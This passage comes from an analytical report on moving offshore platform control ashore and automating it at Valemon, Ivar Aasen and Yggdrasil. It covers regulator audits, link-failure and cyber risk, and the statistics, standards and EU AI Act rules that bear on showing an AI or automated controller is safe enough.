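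Control rooms on platforms have similar problems, so distance may not have caused these. But a platform that people rarely visit is easy to neglect. The staff who looked after Valemon and several other platforms told Havtil that they spent less time on Valemon, and some found it harder to visit. In November 2025, four of Valemon's nine deluge valves, which release water onto a fire, failed a test. Two failed again in February 2026 after repairs, and all nine passed in March. Equinor now tests the valves at the start of every maintenance visit, which makes sense because that is when there are people on board to protect.

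Neither Equinor's announcements nor the audit reports compare incidents or uptime before and after the move. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because Valemon started production only in 2015 and drilling continued for much of the time before the move.

### Ivar Aasen

In January 2019, Ivar Aasen became the first permanently staffed platform in Norway to be run from land, according to Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*. Adomaitis (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*, that four of the roughly 70 people on board were control-room operators. Aker BP kept an identical control room on the platform and did not cut the crew. Former control-room operators would become field operators and go ashore regularly to practise, so they could take back control if the link failed. New operators in Trondheim would spend a week offshore three or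 four times a year to stay familiar with the plant.

Aker BP had set out to improve health and safety by moving control ashore. Its project report concluded that the new arrangement would be as safe as the old one if the company managed the risks, but identified nothing that would make it better in the short term. Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018) criticises the company for not explaining why it had missed its goal. The company probably missed it partly because the same number of people would still be working offshore.

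The move also took away useful face-to-face conversation, which had made up 40–50% of the control-room operators' communication. Aker BP left this figure out of its project report. Video links can replace some of these conversations, but field operators are less likely to set up a call about an odd-sounding pump than to mention it in person.

In February 2024, Lars Høier, who led the Yggdrasil project, told Offshore that Ivar Aasen had given Aker BP confidence that it could run platforms safely and efficiently from land. The same year, the company decided to move control of Ivar Aasen back to the platform. Ivar Aasen shows that a company can run a crewed platform from land for about five years. Without figures for incidents or uptime, neither Høier's statement nor the company's decision establishes how well remote control worked, or whether it was safer or more productive than control from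 the platform.

### Yggdrasil

Yggdrasil is a much bigger step. It stretches for 60 kilometres, has 38 subsea wellheads, and takes all its power from land. Aker BP aims to start production in summer 2027 (Teige, 2026, *Aker BPs båtavgang til Munin tatt av rutetabellen*).

| Platform | What it does | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Munin | Production | None, and no living quarters |
| Hugin B | Wellhead platform | Normally none |
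| Hugin A | Production and drilling, with 42 cabins | Permanent for the first few years; Aker BP then hopes to leave it empty for four weeks in six |

People on Hugin A will be able to monitor the field, but operators in Stavanger will normally control all of it. The two operators there will eventually have to handle everything, including faults and emergencies. Valemon had two operators on duty for one simple platform.

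Yggdrasil's operators will have newer automation and support staff nearby, so two may be enough. Aker BP's experience at Alvheim, another of its fields, is a reason for caution. A 2022 study found a high workload in the control room there, especially for the process operator. According to Havtil, the company responded by temporarily adding a second process operator to the day shift.

### Starting the plant with one button

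Two operators can only start a plant this large if software carries out most of the steps. Aker BP calls its system One Button Startup. It consists of about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for wells. A simplified sequence for opening a well might go like this:

1. Check that no shutdown is active and that the equipment downstream is ready to receive the flow.
2. Open the valves in order, waiting for each one to confirm that it has moved.
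3. Open the choke a little at a time while the pressure and temperature stay within their limits.
4. If a valve doesn't respond or a reading goes out of range, stop and close the well.

None of this needs AI. Høier describes Yggdrasil's control system as conventional, with more instruments and remotely operated valves than usual. Ordinary programming is therefore doing more to reduce operator numbers at Yggdrasil than AI controllers like those at Kawasaki and Yokkaichi have done offshore so far.

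The name "one button" makes it sound as if the operator will have little to do, but this depends on how reliably the sequences finish. Suppose a full start-up needs 40 sequences and each finishes without help 99% of the time. The chance that they all do is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so one start-up in three would need an operator to step in. That operator would take over a plant that is partly running, after a series of steps that someone else programmed.

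The sequences also need upkeep. At Valemon, Equinor and its supplier Honeywell did not have enough staff to make all the changes the control system needed, including some to the sequences, so operators had to work around parts of the system. With 1,800 sequences, Aker BP could face a lot of this work whenever it modifies the plant.

### Havtil's audit of May 2026

On 26–29 May 2026, about a year before the planned start of Yggdrasil, Havtil audited Aker BP's preparations for running it. Havtil (2026) lists four breaches of the rules. The first concerns an "Emergency Disconnect Function", but the published report gives no details of it. The others concern the automated sequences, the analyses behind the control room, and worker participation.

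Aker BP had no written criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences safely. It had not decided whether to treat the system as new technology or as known technology used in a new way, so it had not defined what operators' interaction with it had to achieve. Its staff explained to Havtil, mostly verbally, that a sequence should be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. These are good design rules, but the company could not show how it checked that 1,800 sequences followed them.

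Engineers had tested individual sequences in a simulator, which Havtil considered useful for finding mistakes early. But they had not tested the operators' screens and controls with several sequences running at once, and had no criteria for doing so. This is a serious gap because two sequences that work well separately can need the same flare capacity or the operator's attention at the same moment. With 1,800 sequences, about 1.6 million pairs are possible. The sequences in most pairs would never affect each other, and nobody could test every pair, so Aker BP needs rules for which sequences may run together and how many an operator can follow.

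Aker BP had also chosen a staffing model and built the control room without enough up-to-date analysis of the operators' work. In a 2024 CRIOP review, the reviewers had hardly considered the new digital systems and had said that another review was needed. The company planned to do that review after the platforms were in operation, when the control room would be harder to change.

Analysts who studied the expected workload in 2025 concluded that the job could be mentally demanding and that operators might face conflicting tasks. They listed high workload as a risk even though they assumed all the new digital tools, many still under development, would work as intended. If some of the tools work badly, the workload will be higher than they expected.

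When Havtil's inspectors visited the room, they noticed a simpler problem with noise. They could clearly hear conversations in the support staff's work area. The room is open to that area, and the partition between them can be closed but does not block sound. Nobody had analysed the noise or decided when the partition should be closed.

Worker participation was also weak. Some of the operators who helped develop the digital systems were safety representatives, but they did not take part in that role. No safety representative had helped assess how all the changes together would affect the operators' safety. This was a missed opportunity to hear objections early. The union SAFE had already raised concerns in *Bekymringsmelding vedr IO* (2024) about people on land taking over the control and monitoring of important functions.

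Aker BP told Havtil that its process shutdown functions use neither the process control system nor the subsea sensors, and that it keeps them separate from emergency shutdown. If so, a sequence that goes wrong should not disable the automatic trips. The audit found that Aker BP had not yet gathered the evidence that the sequences, and the two people supervising them, would be safe enough, but it did not show that the sequences are unsafe.

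Aker BP had until 31 August 2026 to tell Havtil how it would correct the problems. Neither appears to have published the reply by early December, so it is unclear whether the company has since tested its operators with several sequences running.

### When the link fails

An onshore operator needs a connection to the platform to control it. On Valemon, the plant shuts down automatically if it loses contact with the control room. This protects the plant without anyone having to act, but it stops production and means the plant has to be restarted. On Ivar Aasen, trained people on board could take over, so a lost connection did not have to stop production, but they had to stay skilled at a job they rarely did.

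Hugin A could use either approach while it has a crew. Once Aker BP leaves it empty for four weeks at a time, nobody will be there to take over. If the connection failed completely, the plant would have to shut down or keep running unsupervised.

Companies reduce the risk by using more than one connection, and Valemon has two that are always active. If each were out of service for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours, and they failed independently, both would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If 1% of the outage time had a cause that affected both, such as a power failure at the control centre, the total would rise to more than five minutes. Even a short break could trip the plant if the system is set to shut down immediately.

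Power from land creates another shared weakness. Havtil warns that a loss of power or communications at Yggdrasil could directly affect Aker BP's ability to monitor and control the platforms and bring them to a safe state. Valves that close automatically without power would still protect the plant, but a power failure could stop all three platforms at once, leaving two operators to handle three shutdowns and then three restarts.

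A remote operator also needs a way to stop the plant if the emergency shutdown system's computers fail. On Ivar Aasen, only the control room on the platform had this function, and Aker BP did not plan to install it in Trondheim. The regulator concluded in September 2018 that this broke the rules. It approved the move about seven weeks later.

### Cyberattack

The link to land also gives attackers another possible way in. In OE Digital's *Big Data, Security & Remote Ops*, a spokesperson for the Australian oil and gas company Woodside said that state-sponsored attackers had made the control systems of critical infrastructure a high-priority target. Equinor kept the Valemon link physically separate from its other networks. Aker BP buys equipment for Yggdrasil from many suppliers, and one weak supplier may be enough to let an attacker in. Havtil found that some of these suppliers were very good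 at cybersecurity while others needed help.

Automatic shutdown is a good defence against an attack that cuts the connection, although it lets the attacker stop production without getting into the control system. False readings are more dangerous because an attacker can keep the connection working while making a rising level in a vessel look normal. The loss-of-contact shutdown then won't act, and the operator can't send someone to look at the vessel. Protection depends on independent trips on the platform that the attacker can't reach.

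### Nobody there to turn a valve

Valemon has more than 150 cameras, partly to replace the field operator's visual checks. They can show a leak, but some jobs, such as freeing a stuck valve, still need a person on site. When Valemon needs someone between maintenance visits, a team of five can fly over from Kvitebjørn, a neighbouring platform. Equinor's risk analysis was based on everyone working the normal rotation on Valemon, so it didn't show the risk to this team, even though Havtil names helicopter flights and time out in the plant as typical sources of risk. A company that counts only the people who no longer live on a platform will therefore overstate the safety gain.

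Getting to Munin is harder because it has no helideck. Maintenance crews will live on a ship, the Olympic Notos, and walk to Munin across a gangway that is also their main escape route. In a separate audit of Munin and the ship in April and May, Havtil (2026) found six breaches of the rules. One was that Aker BP had not formally set a limit for the risk of losing an escape route, which could happen if gas reached the gangway.

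According to Teige, the ship takes 12 hours to reach Munin from the Stavanger area. It should usually be closer during normal operation, but bad weather can still keep people off the platform. A fault that a field operator could fix in ten minutes might then stop production for a day or more. Operators therefore have a reason to keep a slightly faulty plant running until the next visit, and Valemon's bypassed trip shows how long a temporary solution can last.

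### Two operators for a whole field

All of these projects still have operators, but each operator has more to supervise. The people watching Valemon have taken on 11 wind turbines, and two people will eventually run all of Yggdrasil. If Aker BP gave each of Yggdrasil's two production platforms as many operators as Valemon had, it would need four on duty. The company can still say that people are in control, but automation will have replaced half of those operators.

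In 2026, software is replacing operators gradually. It takes over one start-up step or one well at a time, and the company then needs fewer people to watch the result. The change is easy to miss because no machine takes over the whole job at once. This may work very well on an ordinary day. The hardest test would probably be a restart after a power failure, with many sequences running on three platforms and alarms coming from all of them. When Havtil visited, Aker BP had not tested its operators' screens and controls under anything like those conditions.

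If two operators turn out to be too few, Aker BP can add a third in Stavanger, though not on Munin, which has no living quarters. At five people per post and $200,000 a person, the extra post would cost about $1 million a year. Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* puts the cost of the whole development at $12.5–13 billion before tax. Aker BP could therefore easily afford to start with extra operators and reduce the number only after the sequences have worked during real start-ups, shutdowns and lost connections.

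## What would show that a machine is safe enough

Starting Yggdrasil with extra operators would give Aker BP time to see how the automation performs, but the company would still have to decide how much successful operation justifies removing one of them. It could settle this in advance with a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular job and place. Britain made safety cases part of its offshore law after Piper Alpha.

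### What the safety case has to contain

The case that a machine is safe enough starts with the tasks the software will do and the limits within which it may do them, because nobody can test a claim as broad as "AI can run the platform". A company can test, for example, whether one version of the software keeps the level in one separator between its trip points, at stated flow rates and with oil of a stated density.

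| Part of the case | What it has to settle | Example for a separator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What the software decides and what people still do | The software controls the level and chokes wells; people issue work permits |
| Operating limits | The conditions for which there is evidence | Flow, pressure and oil density stay within the range of the trials, and two different level sensors agree |
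| Hazards | How the software could cause an accident or make one worse | It mistakes foam for a low level and closes the outlet |
| Evidence | Analysis, trials and operating records for each claim | Trials on faults that the developers did not use for training |
| Fallback | What happens outside the limits, and what detects the problem | A separate monitor switches to a conventional controller or trips the inlet |
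| Monitoring | What the company measures after installation, and what result would make it withdraw the software | Trips, near-trips and the number of times operators took over |

The company also needs evidence that the fallback works. If the fallback is an operator, the trials should use operators who have been watching a quiet plant for hours and don't know that a fault is coming. If it is an automatic trip, the company has to show that the trip covers the hazard and does not share a sensor with the software.

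Monitoring is necessary because a plant's equipment and procedures change after the trials, while the software keeps applying what it learned earlier. Markussen and colleagues call this model deterioration and recommend regular checks against new data. The company should also decide before installation what would make it withdraw the software, because that will be harder to agree on once the savings have started.

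Judging whether a machine is safe enough also takes a numerical limit on risk. Norwegian rules require companies to set limits for acceptable risk but, as Markussen and colleagues point out, let each company choose its own. For ordinary equipment, shared standards keep the results similar. The industry had no such guidelines for AI in December 2024, so two companies could examine the same software and reach different conclusions about its safety.

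The acceptable failure rate depends on what else protects the plant. If the software replaces an operator counted as a barrier that cuts risk tenfold, for example, the company has to show that the software fails less than one time in ten when it is needed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the software faces a series of faults and either copes with each one or fails. If its chance of failure is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p is below a target, software that fails exactly as often as the target must have no more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. This requires

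n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company must set the number of trials and allowed failures before testing begins. If it restarts the test after each failed attempt, software that fails one time in ten will pass 29 trials in a row in about one attempt out of 21. If engineers correct the software after a failure, they have a new version, and the count of trials restarts from zero.

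Good software can also fail a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. A program that fails once in 1,000 trials on average is ten times better than a target of one in 100, but it has a 26% chance of failing the test.

Alhazmi's language models kept the simulated plant within its limits in all 15 dangerous runs. Even if those runs were independent and representative of real faults, 15 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five.

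Showing that software is better than operators takes more work than showing that it meets a fixed target. If operators fail on 10% of faults and the software fails on 5%, a trial would need to test each on about 430 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each operator handled six faults, the trial would need 72 operators, and probably more because results from the same person tend to be alike.

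Repeating the same fault also adds less evidence than testing a new one. With m runs of each fault, n runs in total are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials, where ρ measures how alike the results for one fault are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a company runs 30 faults ten times each and ρ is 0.5, its 300 runs are worth about 55. With no failures, they would support a claim of less than one failure in 18, not one in 100.

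### Why real emergencies are too few

The Norwegian shelf had 32 potential major accidents in 2025. At that rate, collecting 299 would take more than nine years, even if the same software ran every installation and could have dealt with every incident. Five of the 32 were oil or gas leaks, so collecting 299 leaks would take about 60 years.

Operating records also build up slowly. A controller must run for about 30 years without a dangerous failure to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it has less than one every ten years. By late 2026, the AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki had run for a combined total of roughly 11 years. Even if none had failed dangerously, and pooling three different units made sense, that record would only support a claim of less than one dangerous failure about every three and a half years.

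Another problem with relying on experience, according to Markussen and colleagues, is that a software fault can stay hidden through years of safe operation until a particular combination or sequence of inputs occurs. They add that no agreed method exists for calculating how likely such a fault is.

A company can learn more from the minor upsets that operators deal with every week. It could run the software alongside the operators without letting it act, and record what the software would have done. If ten separators each have 20 high-level alarms a year, the company would collect 299 cases in about 18 months. This would test the software's diagnosis on real data, including the effects of bad sensors and unfinished maintenance. It would not show how the plant would have responded if the software had been in charge, and the software's performance in minor upsets may be a poor guide to its performance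 in severe ones.

### What simulators can add

Simulators can provide enough emergencies for testing, which real plants can't. Running 2,995 one-hour emergencies in real time would take about 125 days on one simulator, or just over a day on 100 copies running at once. Simulations can also include fires, large leaks and failed shutdown valves, which nobody would cause deliberately on a platform.

But the results apply only to faults that the simulator represents. Let c be the share of real faults that it covers, p the software's failure rate on those, and q its failure rate on the rest. The overall failure rate is then

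F = c · p + (1 − c) · q.

Suppose the simulator covers 98% of real faults, and the software fails on one in 1,000 of these and half of the others. The overall failure rate, F, is then about 0.011, or one failure in 91 faults. Removing every failure on the faults the simulator covers would only improve this to one in 100, so more runs of the same kind would achieve very little.

Making the software detect unfamiliar conditions and bring the plant to a safe state would help more. If this cut q from a half to a tenth, the overall rate would fall to about one in 340. A safety case therefore has to test both how the software performs inside its operating limits and whether it detects that it is outside them.

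A company can get some idea of c by checking whether the simulator could have produced past accidents that the developers have not studied. A simulator whose valves always report their true position, for instance, could not have produced the false valve signal at Milford Haven. Few process simulators would include the permit for Piper Alpha's missing relief valve. The company should also feed recorded upsets into the simulator and compare its pressures and levels with the real ones.

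### Updates and answers that vary

When engineers change conventional software, they usually rerun the old tests to check that the results are the same, which is called regression testing. Markussen and colleagues warn that this is hard to apply to AI whose output varies, because a different answer doesn't show that the change broke something.

Engineers can judge the outcome instead, such as whether the level stayed between the trip points, but one successful run of each fault is not enough. If the software fails on a particular fault 1% of the time, a single run will miss the weakness 99% of the time. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so testing 100 different faults would take 29,900 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a trial with real operators.

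Old results also lose value when the software changes. Markussen and colleagues note that hidden dependencies make unwanted side effects quite common even in conventional programs. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every fault, so the company should repeat the trials unless it has good reason to think the old results still apply. This is a strong argument for keeping a fixed version of any model on the platform rather than using one that its supplier can update remotely. However, a fixed version may keep faults that the supplier has already corrected elsewhere.

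The analyses behind a system go out of date too. In a 2021 audit of automated drilling on the rig Transocean Enabler, Havtil found that the companies had not adequately updated their analyses after software changes.

### Equinor and Novos

Norway already requires companies to establish whether new technology is ready, through a process called technology qualification. Havtil's *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, part of the Facilities Regulations, requires a company to set criteria for developing, testing and using the technology. The criteria must represent the conditions of use, and the company must then demonstrate that the technology can meet the safety requirements. The guidance calls for objective proof and counts a known product used in a new way as new technology, so an AI controller from a refinery would probably need qualification before a platform could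 use it.

Equinor's experience with the drilling system Novos shows how a company can do this in the wrong order. Novos, made by NOV, links drilling functions from several suppliers and gives the driller one interface for them. The regulator audited its use on Askepott, a rig run by the drilling contractor KCA Deutag. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) describes these events:

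- From 2018, Equinor's contracts required rig owners to install Novos.
- Equinor treated Novos as an upgrade and began to qualify it only two months after signing the purchase contract.
- In June 2019, Novos passed a factory test meant for the Johan Sverdrup field. Equinor counted this as the basis for "first use" and sent the system to other rigs before anyone had used it at Johan Sverdrup.
- Equinor planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile rigs before installing it more widely, but never did.
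- At least eight facilities had adopted it by the time of the audit.

Engineers had carried out serious technical tests, some of which connected the real control equipment to simulated machinery, but they mostly checked whether the parts worked and could communicate. Equinor expected drillers to monitor Novos and intervene, but it could not show any criteria for judging whether they understood the system and could take over from it.

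The drillers described this kind of problem. Novos gave error messages or did things they found hard to understand, and some said they lost their feel for the well. They usually switched to manual when they doubted the system or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets. KCA Deutag planned a measure on switching from automatic to manual but then cancelled it. Some applications running in Novos could not raise an alarm in the cabin, so the driller depended on a phone call from shore.

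Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Order after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) gave Equinor until 1 October 2022 to introduce temporary safety measures and until 1 May 2023 to draw up proper criteria and show that Novos met the requirements. The regulator met the company three times in 2023 and kept asking it to explain its criteria.

In September 2025, Equinor confirmed that it had installed Novos on more rigs and planned to install it on others. According to Havtil (2025), Equinor had left the system's qualification at the "ready for first use" stage since 2022. Havtil called this a serious breach of the rules. In a new order dated 19 December 2025, it told Equinor to demonstrate by 1 June 2026 that Novos could meet the requirements, and to do so before using the system on any more facilities. Havtil did not order Equinor to stop using Novos where it was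 already installed.

It is unclear whether Equinor met the deadline, because neither Havtil nor Equinor appears to have published the outcome by early December 2026. The 2022 audit describes no accident caused by Novos and does not compare accident rates with and without it. Novos may therefore be at least as safe as manual drilling, but Equinor had not produced the evidence by December 2025, more than six years after the factory test.

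### Vår Energi and borrowed experience

Vår Energi, another Norwegian oil company, told Havtil that the industry had used Novos and Drilltronics, Sekal's automated drilling software, since 2017. It therefore relied on the suppliers' own assessments and good reports from the industry, and decided that neither system needed qualification. Havtil found in December 2025 that Vår Energi had not made its own assessment for installing and using the two systems.

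Experience elsewhere is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how many wells and faults it covers, which versions of the software people used, and how often a driller had to step in. Favorable reports don't include these details. Some of the industry's experience with Novos presumably came from Equinor, which had not finished qualifying it either.

Vår Energi accepted that three other drilling technologies did need qualification. It had no process for this, so it used its general procedure for managing changes. It showed Havtil broad goals but no specific criteria covering people, organisation and equipment. It also could not explain how it would qualify the technologies working together, beyond the tests at installation.

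On 5 February 2026, Havtil (2026) ordered Vår Energi to draw up criteria and demonstrate that its automated drilling technologies met the requirements before using them. The company had two weeks to submit a binding plan. As with Equinor, neither Havtil nor the company appears to have published what happened next.

Aker BP similarly lacked written criteria for its automated sequences at Yggdrasil. Three companies had thus chosen their systems before deciding what evidence would show that the systems were safe. These cases mostly involve conventional automation, which is easier to test than AI.

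### Standards for AI in safety functions

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems and the basis for IEC 61511, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that work on demand, SIL 1 means a risk reduction factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 means 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 means 1,000 to 10,000.

A company usually can't show that a machine meets these levels just by running enough trials. Engineers calculate a failure rate for the hardware but not for the software. Markussen and colleagues explain that the standard's rules for specifying, writing and checking software are so strict that engineers treat software failures as negligible. They accept that this simplification is open to criticism. An annex to IEC 61508 does give trial numbers for existing software with a long record. These are about 30, 300 and 3,000 demands without failure for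 SIL 1, 2 and 3, which match the table above.

AI fits poorly into this system because engineers can't check a trained network line by line against a specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more flexible. It classifies AI by its influence on a safety function, from AI that makes the decision to AI that engineers have kept separate so that it has no effect. It also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

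TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Standards committees have been developing a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to set some. Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification may be useful, but it does not show that a particular controller can handle a blocked separator.

The Norwegian guidance on section 9 recommends DNV-RP-A203, a method for qualifying technology that DNV designed mainly for physical equipment. Markussen and colleagues say this method alone isn't enough for AI and point to DNV-RP-0671, a newer DNV document on AI-enabled systems. DNV publishes both documents and sells assurance services, so it has an interest in companies using them, though the older method does have this gap.

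### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A platform's AI could qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of equipment, such as machinery, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. It could also qualify as a safety component in the supply of gas, which the Act lists as critical infrastructure.

The second route could bring in much of Norway's gas production, but its scope is uncertain. Markussen and colleagues interpret it as covering any AI that could cause a loss of gas deliveries, as well as traditional safety systems. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, describing safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, AI that monitors for leaks could be high-risk while AI that runs the separator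 might not be, even though the separator AI could do more damage. The list does not mention oil supply.

It is also unclear whether some advisory systems count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence decisions. A tool loses this exemption if a company starts using it for a new purpose that makes it high-risk, and it must then meet all the high-risk requirements. A company that plans to use an advisory tool for control later should therefore collect the required evidence from the start.

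Article 14, which contains the human-oversight duty that Ludvigsen supports, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it safely. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Supervision can satisfy the Act without a person approving every valve movement, as long as the supervisor really can intervene. That would be hard to show for a fault that leaves the supervisor half a minute to act.

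As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, including gas supply, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies planning around these dates should check which are in force. Norway is outside the EU, so the Act takes effect there through the European Economic Area agreement and Norwegian law.

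### Whether the rules require an operator

Norway's safety rules mostly specify the required result and let the company choose the method. Havtil describes the rules as technologically neutral and says many already apply to AI, although they may need further development. A company could therefore argue that software controls a plant as safely as an operator does.

The rules are still written for control rooms with people in them. Havtil recommends that at least two people monitor and control a permanently crewed facility from its central control room, with no other tasks that interfere. It gives similar guidance for onshore plants. This guidance is not binding, and a company can choose another solution if it documents that the solution is at least as good. Companies have less freedom with emergency shutdown, because Havtil requires that people can bring the facility to a safe state from "the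 manned control centre".

In Britain, a company must submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. The company has to show that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Independent specialists must also check the safety-critical equipment. This approach could allow a machine operator if the evidence were good enough. A separate 1995 regulation requires a competent manager to be in charge of the installation at all times, but the manager does not have to work the controls.

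US federal rules specify more of the equipment. They list safety devices for production systems, and a company must get approval for any alternative by showing that it protects at least as well. They also require companies to run a safety management system. During drilling, a crew member or company representative must keep continuous watch on the rig floor until the well is finished, unless barriers such as plugs or a blowout preventer have secured it. Software could do the driller's work under this rule, but a person would still have to watch the rig floor.

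None of these rules requires a person to run a production plant in normal operation. Norway comes closest to requiring a control-room operator, because someone has to be there to shut the installation down. A company that wanted to leave the control room empty would need Havtil to change that rule or grant an exemption, even if its software had passed all 2,995 trials.
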